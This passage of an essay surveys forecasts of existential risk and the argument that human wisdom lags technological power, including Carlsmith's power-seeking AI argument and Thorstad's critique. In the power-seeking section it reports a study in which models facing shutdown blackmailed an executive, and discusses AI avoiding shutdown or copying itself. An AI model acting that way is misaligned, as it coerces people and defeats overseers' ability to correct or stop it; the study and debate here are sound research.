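| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Next 100 years | – | 5% | – | – |
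| People concerned about AI, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | – | 20% | – | – |
| AI sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | – | 0.12% | – | – |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests one reason for the difference is that an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors.

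In the Lancet Commission's 2026 report, AI experts put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.1%. For extinction, the figures are 3% and 0.4%. All four match the tournament's medians after rounding, so they are almost certainly the same forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

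In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 AI researchers, though not all of them answered every question. Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The average was about 14%, because a minority gave very high figures. McAleese cites a 2016 survey in which the median researcher also gave a 5% chance, but of an "extremely bad outcome".

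Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel defines this as AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives by 2100, the median expert expects it around 2050 and the median superforecaster around 2047.

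The risk could be higher if advanced AI arrives sooner. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that general or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The panel has different members and uses different definitions, so multiplying the old figure by four would not give a reliable current estimate. The panel's ninth wave is a better source for current opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) introduces this wave, which again included a question about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people.

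### Counting past events

In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) compared ten ways of estimating these probabilities. Broadly, researchers can count past events, build models or ask people for their judgement. They found no best method, but criticised researchers for repeating claims based on poor use of a method when they could have produced better claims. Seth Baum's reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), added that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. He also argued that people do not always need a probability to make a decision. For example, a government can adopt a cheap and clearly useful precaution without first settling whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

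Counting works best for natural dangers, because *Homo sapiens* has survived them for about 300,000 years. A rough statistical rule is that an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance no higher than 3/n. If the chance were higher, the probability of n years without the event would be less than 5%. For natural extinction, the rule gives a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 a century. Ord's estimate is ten times lower, partly because he also considered how long other species have lasted.

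The rule is much less helpful for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* explains that participants in the tournament disagreed about what to count. Most counted no nuclear catastrophes, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted the two bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. With no events in 77 years, the ceiling on the annual probability is 3/77, or almost 4%. That would mean a 98% chance of a catastrophe over a century, so 77 years without one rules out very little.

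Near misses give forecasters more to work with. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, made a rough calculation in *The five biggest threats to human existence* (2014). He assumed that a crisis like the one over Cuba happens once every 69 years, roughly the length of the nuclear age when he was writing, and that it has a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. The yearly chance of war is then

1/69 × 1/3 = 1/207

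The chance of avoiding war in any one year is therefore 206/207. To avoid it for a century, humanity has to be lucky 100 times in a row, so the chance of at least one war is

1 − (1 − 1/207)^100 ≈ 38%

At 1 in 1,000 a year, the same calculation gives about 9.5%. Both results assume that the yearly chance never changes.

These are chances of nuclear war, and the chance of extinction is much lower. If one nuclear war in a hundred killed everyone, a 38% chance of war would mean roughly a 0.4% chance of extinction. The tournament experts' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe was about 15 times their median for extinction from nuclear weapons.

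The one-in-three figure is a guess. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war during the crisis between one in three and even. Even odds would raise the chance of war over a century to 52%, while odds of one in ten would lower it to about 13.5%.

Estimates based on a longer list of incidents still involve guesswork. The Lancet Commission's 21 close calls average about one every three years. The risk over a century would be about 28% if each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a war, but about 3% if the chance were 1 in 1,000. Tournament participants also complained that adjusting for near misses involves guesswork, and some noted that governments may be keeping other near misses secret.

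### Models and opinions

There are no past AI takeovers to count, so the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered six things that would all have to be true by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a reasonable cost (65%).
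- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems with the intended aims than to build systems with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems with the wrong aims seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
- The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The estimate is the product of the six:

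0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His method lets critics identify which step they reject, but each number is still his own judgement. The total may be too high if an estimator is reluctant to put any step's probability close to zero, or too low if they overlook another route to the same disaster.

Most of the other figures come from asking people, whose answers can depend heavily on the wording. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed the public about the chance of extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two versions may also have differed in the sample probabilities they gave as a guide, so the format may not explain the whole gap. One of the institute's employees thought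 the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, because they had thought about the subject before or had practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect could change an estimate tenfold.

AI researchers' estimates can also be inconsistent. The 2023 survey asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the second covers only some of the cases in the first.

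The tournament's results may also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Zack Korman, who was at Oxford when the movement was developing there, told Broad and Metz that many people in the field interpret everything that happens through a story they have believed for over a decade. That might explain some of the experts' alarm, but the story could still be true.

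Forecasts about risks by 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the best forecasters. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual format suits such questions poorly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-range substitutes are hard to find. To address this, the organizers also had participants predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk, but skill at predicting other people's forecasts is a sign of accuracy only if those forecasts are right.

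Medians also don't show how much individuals disagree. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a reader calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

### What debate changed

The tournament offered money to participants who could persuade others, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

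Some participants blamed the format. They discussed the questions in written comments with teammates they knew mostly by username, and one said he often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten his own reasoning.

A smaller project in April and May 2023 gave people a better chance to understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay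 more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. An AI dictatorship over billions of people would not qualify, although Ord would count it.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would remain difficult and that society would respond to the danger. They also distrusted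 long theoretical arguments. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a huge fall in population or well-being. The concerned group gave 40%.

Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator showing that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between them. Even so, many of the sceptics thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One said a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

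### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

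Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes, and the median expert 600,000.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple formulas that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is one reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's estimate.

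The results don't show which group is right about extinction. Participants who did well on the short-range questions gave similar estimates of long-range risk to those who did badly. The superforecasters' errors on AI are a reason to doubt their low estimates of AI risk in particular, since they may have underestimated how soon dangerous systems could exist. But they could still be right that AI won't kill everyone, even though they were wrong about how fast it would learn mathematics.

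### Would AI seek power?

Many of the higher estimates of the danger from AI depend on Carlsmith's argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) contends that defenders of this argument have not shown that AI systems would seek power on the scale it requires.

Arguments that AI will disempower humanity usually begin with the fact that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad accepts this, but he denies that most intelligent agents would therefore pursue power, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

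He also does not think that a system with slightly wrong aims would be dangerous. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have an aim nobody wanted, but that would not make it willing to overthrow humanity. It would do that only if it put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that nothing could outweigh it.

Researchers who expect such extreme errors often point to cases where training has gone wrong. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a worse case, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad replies that the key collector was a very simple system, and that language models already understand instructions better than Russell's imaginary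 machine. When he gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would infect everyone, the model refused and explained why that would be wrong.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. Turner and colleagues (2021) showed in a simplified mathematical model that, for most possible goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which often means avoiding being switched off. Thorstad argues that this result is also too weak to support the argument, because an agent can keep its options open without taking over the world, and developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random.

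His criticism could greatly change the estimate. Suppose someone accepts it and lowers two of Carlsmith's probabilities to 10% each, the probability that well-aimed systems are much harder to build than badly aimed ones and the probability that badly aimed ones seek power. Carlsmith's overall estimate then falls from 5% to about 0.2%, which is closer to the superforecasters' estimate than to his original one.

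The best reply is that a system can understand a moral rule without following it. A model with dangerous aims could have given Thorstad the same answer as GPT-4o, and he concedes that such a system would have reason to hide its plans. How models act when something blocks their goal is better evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues tested 16 leading models in scenarios set at invented companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often tried to blackmail him, and some acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and blackmail is much less serious than overthrowing humanity, but the models still did roughly what Thorstad says he would not do at the bank.

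Thorstad also wants evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of them do. A company may run many thousands of copies of one model, so a single set of bad aims could spread widely.

The concerned group in the 2023 project relied on a comparison with evolution. When humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out, although nobody had set out to exterminate them. The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can destroy others without wanting to rule them. It is weaker as a forecast about AI, because people design and train AI systems and decide whether to release them, while the mammals had no such control over humans.

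Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish that AI would seek catastrophic power. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can agree with him, since that estimate already treats the catastrophe as unlikely. His criticism weighs more against the view that it is probable. Getting the estimate well below 1% would require positive evidence that developers can find and correct dangerous aims in systems much more capable than GPT-4o. It would also require an answer to the deliberate misuse of AI and the gradual loss of human influence, which could both happen without an AI system that seeks power.

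## The argument that wisdom must keep pace with power

Many of the people who warn that humanity may destroy itself start by comparing two rates of change rather than by estimating a probability. Technology makes people more powerful with every generation, while their judgement, their sympathy for strangers and their institutions improve slowly or not at all. On this view, somebody will eventually misuse a power too great for humanity to survive. The complaint predates any weapon capable of destroying humanity. In *Walden* (1854), Henry David Thoreau dismissed inventions such as the telegraph as "improved means to an unimproved end". A philosopher first turned that kind of complaint into an argument about survival seventy years later, after the First World War.

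### Russell before and after the bomb

*Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924) answered the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had written hopefully about what science would do for human happiness. Russell thought it would mostly serve whoever already held power. Science helps people get what they want, so its effects depend on what they want, and he believed that groups of people chiefly wanted to defeat other groups. He compared people to dogs, which overeat when they get the chance because they inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is hard to find. People had likewise inherited instincts for power and rivalry, and industry now gave those instincts far more scope.

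Nobody had nuclear weapons in 1924, and Russell feared the collapse of civilisation, not extinction. His remedy was a world government, which he expected one country, perhaps the United States, to impose by force. It would be cruel at first, but he hoped it would soften once nobody could challenge it. He also imagined improving people's motives directly, with a secret society of physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers on a single day and injecting them with benevolence. But the physiologists would need the injection first, because otherwise they would prefer to make fortunes by making soldiers more ferocious. He concluded that only kindliness could save the world, and that people who lacked it would not bother to produce it.

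Thirty years later, the hydrogen bomb had made extinction a serious possibility. In "Man's Peril", a BBC talk from December 1954 reprinted in *Portraits from Memory and Other Essays*, Russell (1956) said that radioactive dust from a large war could kill everyone, and that humanity had to give up war or die out. (Scientists now worry more about famine than about fallout.) He thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because both sides would start making them as soon as a war broke out.

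Albert Einstein signed a version of Russell's broadcast a week before he died in April 1955. Russell released it that July with the signatures of nine other scientists, and it became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Its most famous line, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", comes from the broadcast, not from Einstein.

Russell explained what he meant by wisdom in "Knowledge and Wisdom", another essay in the 1956 book. Wisdom requires a sense of proportion, so that a person gives every important part of a problem its due weight, and some idea of which aims are worth pursuing. Above all, it means escaping "the tyranny of the here and the now" by caring about distant people and times as well as knowing about them. Russell had also become more hopeful, since he now thought schools could teach wisdom. But the physiologists' problem applies to schools too, because governments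 run most of them. Elsewhere in the book, Russell complains that governments are only too ready to use schools to encourage hatred and suspicion.

One of Russell's examples was a food shortage that he blamed on a lack of wisdom. Medical researchers had greatly reduced infant deaths in Asia and Africa, and he thought the unintended result was too little food for the growing population. The example is weaker now because more technology solved much of the problem. Since the 1960s, the world's food production has grown faster than its population, largely because of new crop varieties, irrigation and fertiliser.

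### What later speakers added

Martin Luther King connected the danger of war with injustice. The line about "guided missiles and misguided men" appears in his book of sermons, *Strength to Love* (1963). In his Nobel lecture in December 1964, he argued that humanity's moral lag also caused racism and poverty. King had unusually good reason to think people could do something about it. The Civil Rights Act had become law that July, less than nine years after the Montgomery bus boycott began. But the American movement could appeal to a federal government with the power to enforce the new law, and no government has similar power over the countries that have nuclear weapons.

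The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that ethics had fallen behind technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he pointed out that traditional moral rules mostly concern people who live near one another at the same time. Technology now allows people to affect the whole planet and distant generations, and their power to act exceeds their power to predict the results. He proposed a new principle that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. When humanity's survival is at stake, he added, they should give more weight to a bad forecast than to a good one. This rule is easier to apply to a new weapon than to a new vaccine, because refusing the vaccine could also be the fatal mistake.

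Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that humans had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He gave the example of a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth, which could also push one towards it. In *Nature* the same year, Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro argued that because large asteroids strike so rarely, the misuse of a deflection system might be a greater danger than the asteroids. Sagan wanted astronomers to track the asteroids but thought that building a way to steer them could wait.

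Martin Hellman, an American computer scientist who helped invent modern cryptography, compared humanity to a 16-year-old with a new licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari, who will either grow up very fast or kill himself. He used the comparison in Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012) and again in Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology*. In the 2012 article, he also explained that people are slow to see the danger because experience has taught them to trust trial and error. For 99.9% of its existence, humanity could wait for clear evidence of a mistake before correcting it. Like Hellman, Bostrom thinks this habit is useless against existential risks.

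Hellman also tried to quantify the danger. He asked hundreds of people to estimate, to the nearest power of ten, how many years nuclear deterrence would last before it failed and destroyed civilisation. Almost everybody thought that 10 years was too short and 1,000 too long, which left 100, or a risk of about 1% a year. At that rate, a child born today would have a less than even chance of living out a normal life. The result depends heavily on the rounding, because anything from about 32 to 316 years rounds to 100. Over an 80-year life, the risk would be about 92% using the lower figure and 22% using the higher one. His respondents also had no special knowledge of the subject, so the survey is better evidence of what people believe than of how likely nuclear war is.

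Others have put more emphasis on institutions. The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012) that humanity combines "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". Barack Obama, the first sitting American president to visit Hiroshima, warned there in May 2016 that "technological progress without an equivalent progress in human institutions can doom us", and said that the splitting of the atom required a moral revolution as well. His administration was then planning to modernise the American nuclear arsenal, at an expected cost of about a trillion dollars over 30 years.

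Popes have made the argument for more than half a century. Paul VI told the United Nations' food agency in 1970 that scientific and economic progress would turn against humanity unless moral and social progress accompanied it. Francis took up the theme in *Laudato Si'* (2015) and cited the theologian Romano Guardini's remark that modern people have not learned to use power well. Leo XIV quotes both Paul VI and Guardini in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical about AI. Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) highlights the observation that "never before has humanity had so much power over itself", which is almost exactly what Francis wrote in 2015.

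Leo's own contribution is to ask who holds the power. A few companies control the data, the computers and the platforms, and he fears that they will also decide which moral views to build into AI systems. This is a problem for the claim that "humanity" has gained power, because most people have gained very little. A villager in Malawi, for example, has no control over nuclear weapons or AI. If a few governments and companies hold nearly all the dangerous power, it may matter more to improve those institutions, or to make them answer to everyone else, than to improve humanity in general.

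In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, Ord (2020) credits Sagan with the idea but gives better evidence that the danger is new. Humanity's long survival implies that the natural risk is very low, so if the total risk today is anywhere near Ord's estimate of one in six, people have created nearly all of it. He wants humanity to become more prudent and patient, traits he calls civilisational virtues.

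The version of this argument with the shortest deadline comes from the AI industry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be only one or two years away, though they could take much longer. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in a single country. He thought humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it was unclear whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough to handle it.

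### Different kinds of wisdom

These speakers appear to agree, but they have different deficiencies in mind and recommend different remedies.

| Speaker | What mainly lags behind | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1924 | Motives | A world government, imposed by force |
| Russell, 1950s | Knowledge and motives | Education and an agreement to give up war |
| King | Motives | Nonviolence, between nations as well as within them |
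| Jonas | Foresight and a sense of duty to later generations | Restraint |
| Sagan | Foresight | More caution, and delaying some technologies |
| Hellman | Motives and foresight | Faster ethical progress |
| Obama | Institutions and motives | Diplomacy and fewer nuclear weapons |
| Leo XIV, for the Vatican | Motives and institutions | Stronger laws, public debate and sometimes a slower pace |
| Ord | Foresight and coordination | Reducing the risk and then keeping it low |
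| Amodei | Institutions | Limited regulation and controls on computer chips |

The claim that humanity needs more wisdom does not specify whether to work first on knowledge, goodwill or treaties. The choice matters because researchers can supply missing knowledge but not missing goodwill, and good treaties may not last long if the leaders who sign them hate each other.

The number of famous people on the list is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not all reach the conclusion independently. The manifesto reuses Russell's broadcast, Ord and Amodei both draw on Sagan, and Leo quotes an earlier pope and a theologian whom another pope had already quoted. Most of them are also not specialists in how morality or institutions change over time, the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

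### The argument in five premises

None of these speakers sets out the whole argument step by step, but most of what they say fits the following version:

1. Technology gives humanity growing power to destroy itself.
2. Whether people use that power safely depends on their motives and institutions.
3. Motives and institutions improve more slowly than the power grows.
4. The wider this gap becomes, the greater the chance of an irreversible disaster.
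5. Deliberate effort can make motives and institutions improve fast enough to prevent one.

Therefore, that effort is urgent.

A moderate form of the first premise is hard to deny. Before 1945 nobody could have endangered humanity on purpose, and now several governments might be able to, although even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The second premise is true but incomplete, because engineers can make some technologies safer whoever uses them. An electronic lock, for example, can prevent a nuclear weapon from working without a code, even if nobody's morals improve. But somebody has to decide to fit the lock, so motives and institutions still matter.

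The third premise is a claim about history, and people have disputed it since Russell's time. The philosopher Karl Popper replied to Russell that people had become good, perhaps too good, but were also rather stupid. If Popper was right, knowledge is what lags, and moral education would do little to fix it.

The fourth premise should be limited to the gap between dangerous powers and the ability to control them, because some new powers, such as vaccines and asteroid-tracking telescopes, make people safer. Nobody has a unit for measuring either side of this gap, so nobody can use its size to estimate the risk. The lack of a unit does not make the premise false, since people can still see that a country has built a new weapon before agreeing on any rules for using it.

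Hellman is unusual in stating the fifth premise openly and giving reasons for it. He points out that over the past two centuries, many countries abolished slavery, gave all adults the vote and improved human rights. The number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to 14,000 when he was writing. He also mentions his own marriage, which he and his wife saved after coming close to divorce.

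These examples support the claim that people can improve, but the premise is that they can improve in time. British campaigners founded their first national committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Brazil did not abolish slavery until 1888. If Amodei is right about AI, the world may have only a few years. Moral education would take longer than that even if it worked perfectly, because today's ten-year-olds will not run governments for several decades. The number of warheads fell faster, but mostly because the Cold War ended and the two largest nuclear powers found agreement easier, so it is a better precedent for a treaty than for moral improvement.

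Hellman ends with advice from one of his mentors, who said that nobody knows whether people are capable of the necessary changes, but that they should assume they are. If they are wrong, "the worst that happens is we go down fighting", and if they are right, they may survive. This reasoning works only if trying to improve humanity is the only plan available. If people could also protect themselves by delaying a dangerous technology, but didn't because they were counting on a moral transformation, the assumption could lead to their deaths.

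### Slowing the technology instead

The first four premises imply that one thing is growing faster than another, but not which of the two people should try to change. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that dangerous power doubles every 10 years, while the ability to control it doubles every 40. After 40 years, power has grown 16-fold and control has only doubled, so the ratio of power to control has grown eightfold. If people slow the growth of power so that it doubles every 20 years, the ratio only doubles over the same period. To get the same result without slowing power, they would have to double control about every 13 years, three times as fast as before.

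Anyone who accepts the first four premises and doubts the fifth should therefore want to slow dangerous technology down. Even someone who accepts all five has a reason to slow it down, because that would give moral and institutional progress more time. Jonas and Leo both drew roughly this conclusion. Leo wrote that norms, safeguards and institutions often develop more slowly than technology, and that adopting AI more slowly can therefore be a form of responsible care. He wanted politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

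Slowing technological development has drawbacks. Ord thinks that without better technology humanity would probably not achieve even 1% of what it could, so he wants people to govern technology more carefully rather than abandon it. A delay could hold up protective inventions as well as dangerous ones. Russell objected that people who agree to ban hydrogen bombs may keep their promise in peacetime but break it when they start to lose a war. His objection still applies to any weapon that people already know how to make.

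Countries would also need some maturity to slow down together, because each would have to resist the temptation to get ahead, but a much more limited kind than Russell's impartial love of humanity. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though each still regarded the other as its main enemy. They needed a shared interest and a way of detecting tests, which were far easier to achieve than goodwill.

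### Why Amodei builds what he warns about

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies making AI more powerful. If he thinks humanity may be too immature for the technology, it seems strange for him to hurry to deliver it. He reports in the same essay that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and is already substantially speeding up the company's development of the next generation of systems.

He answers that stopping AI development, or even slowing it much, is "fundamentally untenable". The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company didn't build it, others would almost as quickly. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on, because they could gain enormous wealth and military power from the technology and nobody has a good way of enforcing a ban. He therefore wants democratic countries to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment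 to autocracies. That would give the democracies a lead of a few years, some of which they could use to build AI more carefully. He also wants laws that apply to all companies in the democracies, so that no company loses by being careful.

This is a reasonable argument that Anthropic would achieve little by quietly closing down. It is less convincing as a defence of the race, because every competitor can make the same argument about the others. If they all act on it, they may produce an outcome that none of them wanted. Anthropic also affects how fast its rivals move, since each new model gives them a reason to release a better one.

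Amodei's support for chip controls also weakens his claim that a wider slowdown is impossible. The controls can work only because advanced AI needs vast numbers of chips that very few factories can make. That dependence would make an international agreement easier to monitor, although governments would still have to want one. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

He calls AI a "glittering prize" and says the money at stake makes it very hard for anyone to impose even simple restraints. Christopher Olah, another founder of Anthropic, spoke about similar pressures at the Vatican in May 2026. According to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), he acknowledged that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence AI developers, and asked for informed critics to tell the companies when they are failing. Acknowledging these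 pressures does not remove the conflict of interest, so governments and the public have good reason not to let the companies judge for themselves whether the world is ready.

Amodei's warning about AI could be right even though his own company builds it. But people have more reason to accept his evidence about how quickly AI is improving, which others can check, than to accept his judgement that the company should keep building it.

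### Humanity as a teenager

The phrase "technological adolescence" comes from Sagan, who used it in *Cosmos* (1980). Amodei took it from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself.

Ord's version rests on a calculation that humanity has lived through a fifth of its expected life, since a typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. For someone who will live to 80, that is the age of 16, which is coincidentally the age of Hellman's driver. If *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old, as many scientists now think, the equivalent age is 24. If it is 200,000 years old but could last for 450 million, as Ord hopes and as horseshoe crabs have done, the equivalent age is less than two weeks.

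Humanity is in some ways like a teenager who gains adult powers before adult judgement and thinks only about the next few hours. But teenagers usually grow up safely because they have parents, who can take away the car keys, pay for the damage or teach them to drive. Humanity has no older and wiser civilisation to do this for it. The nearest equivalents are institutions such as the United Nations, which humanity itself has to design, pay for and agree to obey.

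Teenagers also follow a known path. Their brains keep maturing into their twenties without any special effort, so a 16-year-old who survives another ten years will probably become a better driver. Nothing similar guarantees that humanity will be wiser in a thousand years. Calling the present an adolescence suggests that adulthood comes next, which makes the fifth premise seem more obvious than it is. Amodei's "rite of passage" has the same effect. A community's elders design such a rite so that most young people will pass it, and they know it can be passed because they passed it themselves.

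Teenagers also have peers and predecessors. Insurers know how often 16-year-olds crash because millions have driven before, and a new driver can learn from a friend's accident. Humanity has no such record. People can learn from smaller societies that collapsed, but other societies survived those collapses and could study them.

Finally, a teenager is one person, whereas humanity is billions of people who mature at different rates and die, leaving their children to start again. On the submarine B-59, the captain and Arkhipov differed more in self-control than most 16-year-olds differ from most adults. The danger was that the captain had access to a nuclear torpedo, and the safeguard was a rule that he could not fire it alone.

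The comparison also does not support Hellman's conclusion. A parent who found a 16-year-old in a 500-horsepower Ferrari would take away the keys rather than try to speed up his moral development. Many governments similarly forbid new drivers to drive late at night or carry several friends until they have more experience, and researchers have found that such rules reduce crashes. The comparison is at least as good an argument for slower access to power as for faster ethical progress.

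### The silence of the cosmos

Humanity might hope to hear from any civilisation that had survived its technological adolescence. It has heard from none, and some people take this as a sign that none survived.

Sagan explained the reasoning in *Cosmos* with a formula that the astronomer Frank Drake had devised. It multiplies the number of stars in the galaxy by the fraction with planets, the number of suitable planets per system, the fractions of those on which life, intelligence and technology appear, and the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which a technological civilisation exists. With his guesses for all but the last of these, about a billion planets in the galaxy had at some time produced such a civilisation. If each one destroyed itself soon after inventing radio telescopes, and so lasted for only a hundred-millionth of its planet's lifetime, the number in existence now would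 be

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10

If 1 civilisation in 100 survived and then lasted as long as its planet, there would be

1,000,000,000 × 1/100 = 10,000,000

If there were ten million civilisations, astronomers might have expected to notice one. They have not, which may suggest that the first calculation is closer to the truth and that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves. Amodei similarly imagines the same test taking place on "thousands of worlds".

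But people can infer from the silence only that civilisations are few or hard to detect, not which of the numbers they multiplied was too high. If life almost never begins, or almost never becomes intelligent, the galaxy would be just as quiet even if no civilisation had ever destroyed itself. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents lifeless matter from becoming a visible civilisation, and humanity may already have passed it.

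A rough calculation shows how little the silence should raise a person's estimate of the chance that civilisations destroy themselves. Suppose someone starts with a 45% chance that civilisations almost never arise, a 10% chance that they often arise but nearly always destroy themselves, and a 45% chance that many survive and spread. Silence is expected in the first two cases. Suppose it has only a 10% chance in the third, since the survivors might be far away or keeping quiet. After hearing nothing, the person should raise the chance of self-destruction from 10% to about 17%, and the chance that civilisations almost never arise from 45% to about 76%.

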